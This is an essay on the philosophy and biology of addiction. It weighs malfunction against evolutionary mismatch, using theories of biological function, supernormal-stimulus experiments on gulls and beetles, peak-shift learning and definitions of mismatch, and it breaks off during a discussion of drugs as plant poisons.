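# Addiction, Supernormal Stimuli and Evolutionary Mismatch: Malfunction or Normal Function in a New Environment?

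## The question, and two theories of what a part is for

Addiction is the continued use of a drug, or pursuit of another reward such as gambling, despite serious harm to oneself. Suppose a man has injected heroin for ten years. He has had repeated infections and lost his job, and his wife has moved out with the children. He knows that heroin is the reason. He has tried to stop several times, but this morning he bought some again. What, if anything, in this man is not working?

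Much of a heroin addict's brain plainly still works, since finding money, a dealer and a usable vein every day takes memory, planning and a fairly steady hand. One common explanation for his addiction is that his brain is diseased because a part that should restrain him has broken, probably through the drug's effects. A rival explanation is that the parts of his brain that evolved to deal with food, pain and company are working as they always have, but in an environment that now contains heroin. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a difference between present and ancestral environments stops a trait from doing what it evolved to do, or makes it worse at it. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The same two rival explanations are given for why people overeat or gamble to their own harm.

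This dispute is partly about how brains behave, which experiments can settle, and partly about what brains are supposed to do. A scan may show that a region responds weakly to ordinary rewards, but whether that response is a failure depends on what the region is for.

### What the diagnosis records

A doctor's diagnosis does not decide the matter. The American Psychiatric Association's current manual, DSM-5-TR (2022), lists the man's condition as opioid use disorder. A clinician makes the diagnosis when a pattern of use causes significant impairment or distress and the person meets at least two of eleven criteria within twelve months:

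- taking more of the drug than intended, or for longer
- wanting or trying to cut down, and failing
- spending a great deal of time getting the drug, using it or recovering from it
- craving it
- failing in duties at work, school or home
- continuing in spite of trouble with other people
- giving up other activities
- using in physically dangerous situations
- continuing in spite of a known physical or psychological problem that the drug causes or worsens
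- tolerance, which means needing more for the same effect
- withdrawal

Two or three of these count as a mild disorder, four or five as moderate, and six or more as severe. The severe end is roughly what people mean by addiction. The manual has a similar list for gambling.

The man easily meets six of the eleven criteria. They all concern what he does, feels or suffers, so a clinician can tick every one without finding a part that has failed. The manual's general definition of a mental disorder includes an underlying "dysfunction", but none of the criteria tests for one. Even tolerance and withdrawal, which look most like bodily faults, do not count towards the diagnosis in patients who take opioids only under proper medical supervision, although their bodies have adapted in much the same way. So people who think addiction is a malfunction and people who think it is normal function in a new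 environment can agree on every diagnosis.

### Function, accident and failure

The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. A doctor can learn a good deal from the noise, but the heart's function is to pump. The handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* explains the difference by what accounts for the heart's existence. There are creatures with hearts today because hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in that. An effect can therefore be useful without being a function. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini imagine an office worker whose headache sends him out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saves his life, but that is not its function.

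A theory of function also has to allow for failure. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so anything with the function of a pump must be able to pump. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) objects that purposes can go unfulfilled. A defective can opener may not open cans, and a diseased heart may be unable to pump, though pumping is still its biological purpose. On Cummins's definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain because of their place in the water cycle. That is a good way to describe the water cycle, but clouds that bring no rain have not malfunctioned, because they have no purpose in Millikan's sense.

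If a part's function were whatever it currently does, the heroin user's brain would be working properly by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether it had malfunctioned.

### Two theories

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) takes this formula as the starting point of the modern debate about why parts exist. The formula fits the heart, but it also fits things that have no function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse described a laboratory hose that cracks and leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The crack is still there because it leaks gas, and the leak results from the crack, yet leaking gas is not the crack's function. A craving that lasts because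 it disables the person who would end it has much the same structure. Two later theories keep Wright's formula but restrict it in different ways.

The selected-effects theory, also called the etiological theory, is chiefly the work of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. It holds that a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of its kind. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which inherited such hearts, so the function of a heart is to pump. Hearts also make noise, but this is not their function because it made no difference to survival. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it belongs to the same lineage, and so it is malfunctioning. *A Domino Theory of Disease* (Fagerberg, 2024) adds that the selection must have occurred in recent evolutionary history. Millikan's own notion, proper function,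 rests on copying in general, and she extends it to learned behaviours, customs and words.

According to the organizational theory, a part's function is what it currently contributes to maintaining the organized system that in turn maintains the part. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, introduce the idea by comparing a rock with a living cell. A rock holds together because its molecules sit in a stable lattice. It does no work to stay a rock, and if it splits there are two rocks. A cell has to take in energy and keep repairing itself, and if cut at an arbitrary point it usually falls apart into its chemicals. They argue that it makes a real difference to a system like the cell whether a process helps keep the whole going, and that to serve a function is to help in this way.

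The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, takes waste away and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. The body in turn builds the heart and keeps it supplied. The heart's noise contributes nothing to this circle. Mossio and his colleagues add further conditions, chiefly to exclude candle flames, which also sustain themselves but have no distinct parts doing distinct jobs. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, judge failure by what the other organs need. The liver, lungs and veins all depend on the heart pumping at a suitable rate, so a heart that doesn't is failing at its function.

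On both theories, then, the heart is there because it pumps. According to the selected-effects theory, animals have hearts today because ancestral hearts were selected for pumping. The organizational theory instead explains the heart's presence within a single life, since the animal and its heart would die if the pumping stopped.

The two theories disagree about an exact double of a living person, formed when a freak accident throws scattered molecules together. Millikan accepts that the organ beating in the double's chest would have no function, because it has no history. It would resemble a heart with a purpose only as fool's gold resembles gold. Christensen and Bickhard see a basic flaw in this approach. If two bodies can be causally identical while only one has functions, then having a function makes no difference to how anything works. They also object that the selected-effects theory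 counts mild short-sightedness and total heart failure equally as malfunctions, whatever their effects on the animal. That objection seems weaker, since a theory of which parts have failed need not also explain how much each failure matters. Fagerberg worries about the self-maintenance theory, because some diseases also maintain themselves and the theory should not imply that they have functions.

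The choice between the two theories doesn't change the verdict on hearts, because hearts do for us what they did for our ancestors. Heroin addiction is a harder case, because the brain's response to reward may do something quite different for someone using heroin today than it did for people a hundred thousand years ago.

### Broken, misplaced, without a function, or harmful

The fact that something is killing a person does not show that a part of him has failed, though people often infer this. One reason the inference fails is that most of a part's effects also depend on things outside it. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which feeds the tissues, which keeps the animal alive. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that only the pumping is the heart's function, because the heart does it more or less on its own. When a clot blocks an artery, the blood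 stops circulating but the heart still works. They compare this to repairing a car. When a car will not go, every part of the engine is failing to make it go, but it would be silly to replace the crankshaft if the fault is in another component. Many philosophers instead count all these effects as functions of the heart, at different levels of description. Neander was one of them, but even she held that the heart malfunctions only when it cannot do what is most specific to it.

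With that in hand, four situations come apart.

A part may be broken. The db/db mouse, a laboratory strain, becomes obese because a mutation leaves it with faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that helps to control hunger. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, takes this example from the philosophers Matthewson and Griffiths, who hold in *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017) that an organism is in a pathological state only if something has gone wrong for it biologically. In the mouse, the fault is clearly in the leptin receptors. If ten years of heroin have damaged the circuits with which the man once checked his impulses, he too has a broken part.

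A part may also be working normally but in the wrong surroundings. Fagerberg's example is a gosling that hatches near a fox. Newly hatched goslings attach themselves to the first large, suitably moving object they meet, normally their mother, so this one attaches itself to the fox. The mechanism has worked exactly as it does in every other gosling, but this gosling may well die as a result. Matthewson and Griffiths give another example, male glow-worms that fail to find mates among the artificial lights of a town. If the man's brain learns from heroin just as it would learn from food, then it too is working normally in the wrong surroundings.

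A part may also have no function in the respect that concerns us. A heart that beat silently would not be malfunctioning, because making noise is not one of its functions. Reading is a harder case. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped any part of the brain for it, so on the usual selected-effects view a brain that reads badly is not thereby failing at anything it evolved to do. Critics therefore treat dyslexia as an objection to the view. Perhaps no part of the human brain has the function of turning down injected opioids, just as no part of the skin has the function of stopping bullets. If so, the man's failure to turn them down is not a malfunction, even if it ends badly.

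Harm to the person is separate from all of these. Someone with one failed kidney and one good one can be perfectly healthy, and someone who chooses sterilization has disabled a biological function and may be glad of it. Conversely, Matthewson and Griffiths point out that carbon monoxide can poison a person whose every mechanism is working as selection shaped it. The psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield requires both a failed function and a harm before he will call a condition a disorder. The heroin user is clearly harmed, but that harm alone is not evidence that a part of him is broken.

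Several of these descriptions can be true of the same man, either at once or in turn. A sound mechanism can break after years in a bad environment, so "mismatch" could be the right account of his first month on heroin but not of his tenth year.

### Goals that damage their owner

A further puzzle is how an animal's goals relate to the functions of its behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that when a bird dances to attract mates, it hardly matters whether we call attracting them the dance's function or its goal. He also notes that the goal of a behaviour can usually be treated as a goal of the animal, so a swallow that flies south has the goal of reaching warmer places. But the goal and the function can differ. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. They track light, but the benefit is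 probably safety from predators. Even so, they achieve the goal and the function together, and both are good for them.

Heroin is not good for a man addicted to it, but getting it looks like a goal by any ordinary test. The philosopher Ernest Nagel named two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different routes, and persistence means that it corrects for disturbances on the way. If the police close one street, the man takes another, and if his dealer is away, he finds someone else.

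If functions fix an agent's goals, how can this man have heroin as a goal? Mossio and his colleagues identify the goals of a self-maintaining system with the stable states through which it can continue to exist. If that covered all of a person's goals, then either the man does not really have heroin as a goal or heroin somehow helps him continue to exist, and both are hard to believe. The selected-effects theory can more easily allow for harmful goals, because an effect that once helped our ancestors may hurt us now. But selection favoured no one for seeking heroin. On this theory, the man's goal would be something older, perhaps relief from pain, and heroin would be a mistaken means to it. Yet he may know what heroin does and want it anyway.

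Some psychologists would say that the goals here are ordinary. Kopetz and Orehek (2015), in *When the End Justifies the Means*, suggest that drug use, overeating and even self-harm are means to people's goals, and so may be successful self-regulation with terrible consequences. That may fit a man who injects drugs to relieve his distress. But it doesn't explain where the goals come from, or help with a person whose goal is the damage itself. A reader raised suicide as such a case with Dong and Piccinini, who tie functions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Piccinini answered that some creatures can pursue nonbiological goals, including death, and that one can define functions relative to those goals too. He added that someone still has to explain how the biological and nonbiological goals are related.

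## Supernormal stimuli: when the imitation beats the real thing

A herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent then coughs up food for them. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen tested which features of the beak the chicks respond to. He and his colleague Perdeck found that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked quite unlike a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck called such objects supernormal stimuli.

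If a healthy chick can prefer a painted rod to a model of its parent's head, a strong but useless preference is not in itself a sign of malfunction. The same might be true of a person's preference for heroin over food.

### What the gull chicks pecked at

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that an innate response depends on only a few features of the surroundings, which he called sign stimuli. A territorial robin attacks a tuft of red feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin, which has a brown breast. The effects of sign stimuli also add up. A male grayling butterfly is most likely to chase a female that is dark, near and fluttering. Males responded poorly to a white model that glided past, but Tinbergen's group could improve the response equally well by painting the model dark or making it flutter. Gull chicks can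 therefore peck often at an object that lacks most of a gull's features, as long as it has enough of the sign stimuli.

The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had already found some evidence that the red patch on a gull's beak affects how often chicks peck. He offered newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its patch painted yellow to match the beak. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Tinbergen extended the test with cardboard heads that had patches of various colours.

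In Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, although people often cite his experiment as proof that they prefer red. He later blamed his design, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to allow for this. His accounts of the experiment then became less and less accurate. The biologist Carel ten Cate found the discrepancies in Tinbergen's old data sheets at Leiden, and some of his students suggested repeating the experiment, according to a blog post by his former doctoral student Machteld (2013).

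ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran it in two versions, using replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, red again failed to come first, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed correctly about an experiment that he described but never carried out.

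Real gulls have a red patch, however, so a preference for it is not supernormal, and the rod has to be tested separately. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it on a close relative of the herring gull. Thirty-one incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old, pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in thirty seconds, about a quarter more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a cardboard gull's head in profile.

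Ross-Smith then added the rod's features to the cardboard head one at a time. The 22 chicks pecked 10.4 times at the ordinary head and 20.9 times at the rod. Adding three white stripes to the head raised its score to 17.1, while making its beak longer or thinner had almost no effect. A red beak scored 13.9, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Contrast may matter in other seabirds too. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that tern chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, the natural colour in the breeding season, than at a red beak with a black tip.

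In a further experiment with 22 chicks, the rod's advantage over the ordinary head nearly disappeared, at 22.0 pecks to 20.1. The other four models in that series each had three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that these stimulating models made the chicks peck more at everything. The preference also has a limit. When Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks painted knitting needles of seven thicknesses, pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm.

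Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because it resembles a parent's beak seen from below, as a crouching chick might see it. Ross-Smith tested this with a cardboard head drawn from beneath, but it received only 16.2 pecks, no better than the head in profile. The rod may instead look like a worm. Earlier researchers had noticed that gull chicks call out to model heads but are fairly quiet while they peck at rods, and Ross-Smith's chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped. If so, the chick is trying to eat the rod and has not mistaken it for its parent. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the preference is a useless by-product of how the chick's nervous system is built.

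### Giant eggs

A greylag goose that sees an egg just outside her nest stretches out her neck and rolls the egg back in. Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described the movement in 1938. Once the movement starts, it runs to completion, and a gigantic egg will also trigger it, as Dewey (2007) explains in an online psychology textbook. A herring gull choosing between her own egg and a much larger model beside the nest has been known to roll in the model.

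Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends tested this in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how he decorated about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns, made others square or enormous, and put them in place of real ones. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes and colours.

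In Tinbergen's tests, herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well if the shape was right, but they threw red objects out of the nest. One gull that was offered a red wooden egg repeatedly started to sit on it, then stopped to peck at it. Tinbergen concluded that the shape triggered the sitting and the colour triggered the pecking, so the gull was responding to each feature separately rather than to the egg as a whole.

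### Beetles and beer bottles

The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* is golden-brown and about 4 cm long. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and cannot fly. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

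The two men then laid four of the bottles side by side on open ground. Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that no male left unless they removed him. Another male clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from small bumps on its surface attracted the males. The female's back is also brown and textured. *Jewel Beetle*, a note from the photo agency Lochman Transparencies, adds that in species whose females are much larger than the males, males tend to prefer the biggest females.

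These observations show that males treat bottles as females, but not that they prefer bottles to females. To test preference, researchers would have needed to offer males a bottle and a female side by side, or better, bottles of several sizes, as Ross-Smith did with rods. The males' reluctance to leave the bottles makes a preference plausible, but six beetles and four bottles are too few to establish one.

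### Why the response overshoots

One explanation, from Staddon (1975) in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, is that selection acts against errors only in the direction in which animals have made them. Suppose that gulls sometimes rolled pebbles into their nests, and that the pebbles were mostly smaller than eggs. Gulls that preferred small objects would then have left fewer descendants. But if nothing egg-shaped and larger than an egg ever lay near a nest, a preference for giant eggs would not have reduced the number of descendants a gull left.

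That explains why gulls have no check on liking giant eggs. It is less obvious why a gull prefers them to her own, but experiments on learning help explain it. In 1959 the psychologist Hanson described an effect now called peak shift. After an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never met, which differs from the rewarded one in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

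An experiment summarized in the Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* gives an idea of the size of the effect. Birds learned to peck a key when it was lit in one colour but not in another. The experimenters then tested them on a range of colours without giving food. Every bird pecked most at a colour shifted from the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one. Among birds trained by classical conditioning, peak rates were 33% to 80% higher than rates at the rewarded colour.

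The usual explanation goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence in the 1930s. *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons* (Pearce, Esber and colleagues, 2008) tested his proposals. In his account, reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades for stimuli less like it. Non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, which is strongest at the unrewarded stimulus and fades in the same way. The strength of the animal's response is the first tendency minus the second.

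Suppose the stimulus is the size of an object, x, and that the animal has found a reward at size 10 and none at size 8. Let the tendency to hold back be half as strong as the tendency to respond. The response is then

R(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5·exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

| Size x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Response R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 0.882 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
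| 10 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 10.6 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 11 | 0.882 | 0.162 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

R peaks where its slope is zero, which gives x − 10 = 0.5·(x − 8)·exp((9 − x)/2), so x ≈ 10.6. The tendency to respond peaks at size 10, where its curve is flat, so a slightly larger object reduces it very little. The tendency to hold back is still falling steeply there, so the larger object reduces it more. The response at 10.6 is about 6% stronger than at 10, and every size between 10 and about 11.2 produces a stronger response than the rewarded size.

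The peak moves if the training changes. With the unrewarded size at 12, the peak falls at 9.4, so the animal prefers objects smaller than the rewarded size of 10. With the unrewarded size at 4, which is easy to tell apart from 10, the peak is at 10.03, almost exactly the rewarded size. The preference for larger objects also has a limit, since an object of size 12 draws a weaker response than the rewarded one. Ross-Smith's chicks showed broadly the same pattern when they pecked less at very thick rods.

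Selection might produce a curve over many generations similar to the one learning produces within a lifetime, with Staddon's pebbles taking the place of the unrewarded stimulus. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, tested a similar process in a simple artificial neural network. The input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented a female's response. They trained the network by a procedure that mimics natural selection, as Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes. The trained network responded more strongly to exaggerated males than to the males it had been trained on, although the training had not rewarded this.

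Enquist and Arak call such biases inevitable in any mechanism that recognizes signals, and suggest that the biases may be enough to explain the evolution of long tails and other ornaments. Some real birds fit this well. Female widowbirds prefer males with artificially lengthened tails, and female least auklets prefer males with a crest, although their species has none. But "inevitable" is a strong word for a result from very simple networks, and not every exaggeration works. Hailman found in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* that the chicks pecked no more at an extremely long, thin bill than at a standard one.

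### Has the beetle malfunctioned?

One could describe the function of the male beetle's recognition mechanism broadly, as getting him to a female, or narrowly, as making him land on large, brown, shiny, bumpy objects. When he landed on the bottle, the mechanism performed the narrow function perfectly but failed to achieve the broad one, for which ancestral males were selected. Even on the broad description, this was not a malfunction, because a malfunction is an inability to do what a part is supposed to do, and he could still have mated with a female if one had been there. His case is like that of the gosling that attaches itself to a fox. A male would have a malfunction if he met a female and did not respond.

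The attraction to bottles is not itself a function either, because no ancestral male left more descendants by mounting them. If the attraction is an overshoot of the kind Enquist and Arak describe, it is a by-product of a mechanism selected for something else, much as the noise a heart makes is a by-product of its pumping. If males evolved to prefer larger females because larger females lay more eggs, the preference for size has a function, but its extension to bottles does not.

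His failure to give up is the part of the story that most resembles addiction. It looks more like a fault, but it may not be one. A rule for leaving evolves only if males that stay too long do worse than males that leave. If real females always either mated or moved away, males never needed such a rule, and lacking one is not a malfunction.

Supernormal stimuli also occur in nature. A young cuckoo's large, colourful gape and intense begging call stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do. The foster parents' feeding response is also working normally, even though it causes them to lose their own brood.

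### Sweets, pornography and cosmetics

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Barrett (2010) says that people now manufacture supernormal stimuli for themselves, "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". Barrett advises us to learn to recognize them, and then to trust our instincts less and our intellect more. But the list is so broad that almost anything popular and bad for us could go on it, and it is hard to see what natural object an atomic bomb exaggerates. To show that an object is supernormal, researchers have to name the feature that people respond to, vary it beyond its natural range, and find that the response is stronger there than within that range.

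Sweetness is easy to test, and psychologists have often done so by asking people how much they like water with different amounts of sugar dissolved in it. Many people like it most at roughly 10% sugar and less above that, though some keep liking it more as it gets sweeter. Ripe grapes contain more than 10% sugar. The comparison is rough because grapes are also sour, but it gives little reason to think that sweetness alone makes sweets supernormal. The combination of sugar with fat, which is rare in wild foods, is a better candidate. Feeding trials that compare whole diets can show that people eat more of one than another, but not which feature of the food is responsible.

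The claim that cosmetics act as supernormal stimuli has better support. The psychologist Richard Russell found that women's eyes and lips contrast more with the surrounding skin than men's do, and that make-up increases the difference. Raising the contrast in photographs made women's faces more attractive and men's less so. This manipulated a specific feature and had the predicted effect, though a full test would keep raising the contrast until the effect reversed. Ross-Smith also cites Costa and Corazza (2006), who compared artists' portraits with photographs and found that the artists had made the eyes larger and rounder. This is weaker evidence because it concerns what artists draw, not how strongly viewers respond.

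The claim that pornography is a supernormal stimulus is mostly assertion. In many respects a picture is a poorer stimulus than a person, since it has no smell or warmth and doesn't respond. Some pornography does exaggerate bodily features, and researchers could test whether arousal peaks when those features exceed the natural range. But the internet mainly adds quantity and novelty, and an endless supply of ordinary stimuli is not the same as a supernormal stimulus.

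Even a clear result in people would not establish where the preference comes from. Peak shift can arise from a few hours of training with coloured lights, so an adult's taste for exaggerated faces or flavours may come from learning rather than from an ancient instinct.

The idea is also hard to apply to addiction because these experiments don't show the response to a supernormal stimulus growing with exposure. The chicks that ten Cate and his colleagues tested lost interest in the model they saw most often, and Ross-Smith's chicks also tended to peck less as the trials went on. Those tests were short, and heroin users take years to reach the state of the man who has injected for a decade. Still, his craving has persisted through thousands of exposures, and an exaggerated stimulus alone does not explain why.

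## Evolutionary mismatch, and whether drugs are new to our species

A man who injects heroin is not responding to an exaggerated version of anything he can see or taste, so if his environment is at fault, it must be at fault in a different way from the jewel beetle's. Evolutionary mismatch is a broader idea that may cover both cases, but researchers disagree about what it means and whether drugs are an example of it. If our ancestors regularly ate drugs, evolution is unlikely to have left us unprepared for them.

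### What counts as a mismatch

The idea of evolutionary mismatch is at least a century old. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, cite an author who in 1922 explained poor mental health with a "Theory of the Cave Man in the Modern City". The term "mismatch" dates only from 1988, and writers have since defined it in several ways.

In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) define a mismatch as a harm that arises when a trait that evolved in one environment ends up in another. Birds on remote islands, for instance, often evolve to be unafraid of mammals, which is disastrous once predatory mammals arrive. Lloyd and colleagues count this as a mismatch whether the fearlessness was once useful, because it left the birds free to do other things, or made no difference. They also count harms that barely affect reproduction,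 such as diseases of old age, because people suffer from them.

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas drops the requirement of harm. On his definition, a trait is mismatched when a change in the environment prevents or weakens the effect for which selection favoured it. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. In a house with no cats, these mechanisms never do what they evolved to do, so this is a mismatch even though the mice are better off. Morphine during surgery would also create a mismatch. Pain evolved to make injured animals protect themselves, and morphine prevents this, to the patient's great benefit.

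Bourrat and Griffiths object that nobody in evolutionary medicine uses "mismatch" like this. Researchers in that field use it for one explanation of why organisms are badly adapted, namely that the environment changed faster than the organisms could adjust. If W is an organism's fitness, E1 the environment to which it adapted and E2 the one it lives in now, there is a mismatch when W(E1) > W(E2). E1 is a weighted average of the environments in which the trait evolved, not a particular place and time such as the African savannah. The mice have always lived in a patchwork of places with and without cats, and a mouse in a safe house adjusts by being less frightened.

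They also distinguish evolutionary mismatch from developmental mismatch, in which a body prepares early in life for conditions that never come. A fetus whose mother is short of food may develop a metabolism suited to scarcity. If the child then grows up with plenty to eat, it may have a higher risk of diabetes. This can happen even if the species' environment has not changed, because even the best rule for predicting future conditions is sometimes wrong.

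The choice of definition affects whether smoking counts as a serious mismatch. Cigarettes mostly kill people after they have had their children, so by a strict measure of fitness smoking may be only a mild mismatch, whereas Lloyd and colleagues' definition can count the lung cancer. Cofnas's definition is the most useful for asking whether an addict has a broken part, because it separates whether a trait still produces its selected effect from whether anyone is worse off. Bourrat and Griffiths point out that, under it, an animal living on a single new food that suits it perfectly is oddly classed as badly mismatched, because its mechanisms for balancing its diet have nothing to balance. That is a good reason for doctors to prefer another definition, but it is not a serious problem for someone who wants to know what a part's function is.

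### Four ways for a trait to fail

Cofnas sorts mismatches into four types. In the first, the trait does not develop properly. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors once gave to pregnant women for nausea, left many of their children with stunted arms that could not grasp. In the second, the trait develops normally but has no effect. The black-spotted white coloring of peppered moths in England hid them against lichen-covered trees until factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark.

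The other two types involve traits that respond to information. In a misrepresentation, the organism gets its surroundings wrong. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, pull them north and downwards, away from surface water that has too much oxygen for them. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would lead them up to the surface. The male jewel beetle that mistakes a bottle for a female is another example.

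In a misresponse, the animal perceives its surroundings correctly, but its usual response no longer leads to the usual result. Konrad Lorenz described how a cat in a closed room behaves when live mice keep arriving. It eats the first few and kills some more without eating them. Then it catches mice and lets them go, and finally it only stalks them. Each step of the hunt has its own appetite, and the appetite for stalking is the largest, presumably because most hunts in the wild fail early.

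Sugar is mainly a case of misresponse. The tongue correctly detects the sugar in a doughnut, but eating as much sugar as possible was beneficial only when it was scarce. Artificial sweeteners are a case of misrepresentation, because sweetness normally indicates energy and they supply almost none.

Slot machines are harder to classify. When someone throws a stone at a bird and just misses, the near miss is evidence of good aim, so it makes sense to throw again. A near miss on a slot machine isn't evidence of anything, so a player who finds one encouraging may be misrepresenting a game of chance as a game of skill. But many gamblers keep playing even though they can state the odds correctly, which looks more like a misresponse.

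Heroin fits more than one type. It stops pain from having its normal effect, which is the second type. If it also produces a signal in the brain that something very good has happened when nothing has, that is a misrepresentation. It is an unusual one because the user knows he is injecting heroin, unlike the beetle, which is mistaken about the object in front of it.

### What a claim of mismatch has to show

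Lloyd and colleagues argue that claims about mismatch, which critics often dismiss as "just-so stories", are as testable as any others if they are specific enough. Researchers making such a claim should identify the trait, the environment in which it evolved and the new environment, and show how the new environment makes the trait harmful. They should also specify which population evolved the trait and how its members inherit it.

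Their model case is aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels, where the eggs die. The biologist Gábor Horváth and his colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarized light it reflects. They found by measurement that the panels polarized light even more strongly than water does. Insects given a choice preferred the panels. The team then added white borders, which do not polarize light, and this made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. This last step is the most convincing because the team altered the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as predicted.

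Nobody has evidence this good for addiction, partly because it is hard to identify which evolved trait is mismatched. Lloyd and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with hardening of the arteries. The condition may hardly have existed among our distant ancestors, so it cannot be a trait that evolved in their environment and must come from older traits interacting with something new. Addiction probably can't be the evolved trait either. A better candidate is something like the ability to learn from reward, which animals need in order to find food.

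The modern environment, with its heroin, syringes and dealers, is easy to describe, so most of the argument about evolutionary mismatch is about the ancestral one. If our ancestors regularly took drugs, the two environments are more alike than the mismatch claim requires.

### The hijack account

Nesse and Berridge (1997) gave the best-known version of the claim in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*. They argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them are new, and are harmful because they bypass the brain's normal processing of information and act directly on ancient mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. A drug that causes pleasure falsely signals a benefit to survival or reproduction. This signal "hijacks" the mechanisms of both wanting and liking, so a person may keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy. Most neuroscientists who hold this view give a central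 role to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward.

Nesse and Berridge add that drugs that block bad feelings can disable useful defences. But as Nesse acknowledges in *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse*, people routinely block pain, coughs and anxiety quite safely. So interfering with an evolved emotion is not always dangerous, and a full account has to explain why heroin is worse than cough syrup.

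"Drugs have been with us for a long time," said Nesse, quoted in *Why Drugs Please Humans* (Cowles Business Media, 1998). He said that their purity, availability and delivery had changed, and compared the result to a new virus. Sex and chocolate also act on the reward system, but in his view natural pleasures have built-in dampening mechanisms that drugs bypass. The addiction researcher Keith Humphreys argues similarly in a Stanford Medicine article (2025) that the brain's vulnerability hardly mattered until "global commerce and industrial chemistry" made highly addictive substances easy to get.

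The neuroscientist Roy Wise called addiction a recent phenomenon that depends largely on controlled fire, the hypodermic needle, and the cork and bottle. But people have controlled fire for several hundred thousand years, so it doesn't help explain why addiction would be recent.

### Drugs as poisons

Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, called this the conventional evolutionary view and asked whether drug-seeking might instead be an adaptation. Their later work starts from the fact that nicotine, cocaine and morphine are plant poisons that interfere with the nerves of animals that eat the leaves. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) describes an experiment in which wild tobacco engineered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to animals as normal plants did. If these chemicals evolved because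 they deterred animals, it is strange that people find them rewarding, which Sullivan and colleagues call the paradox of drug reward.

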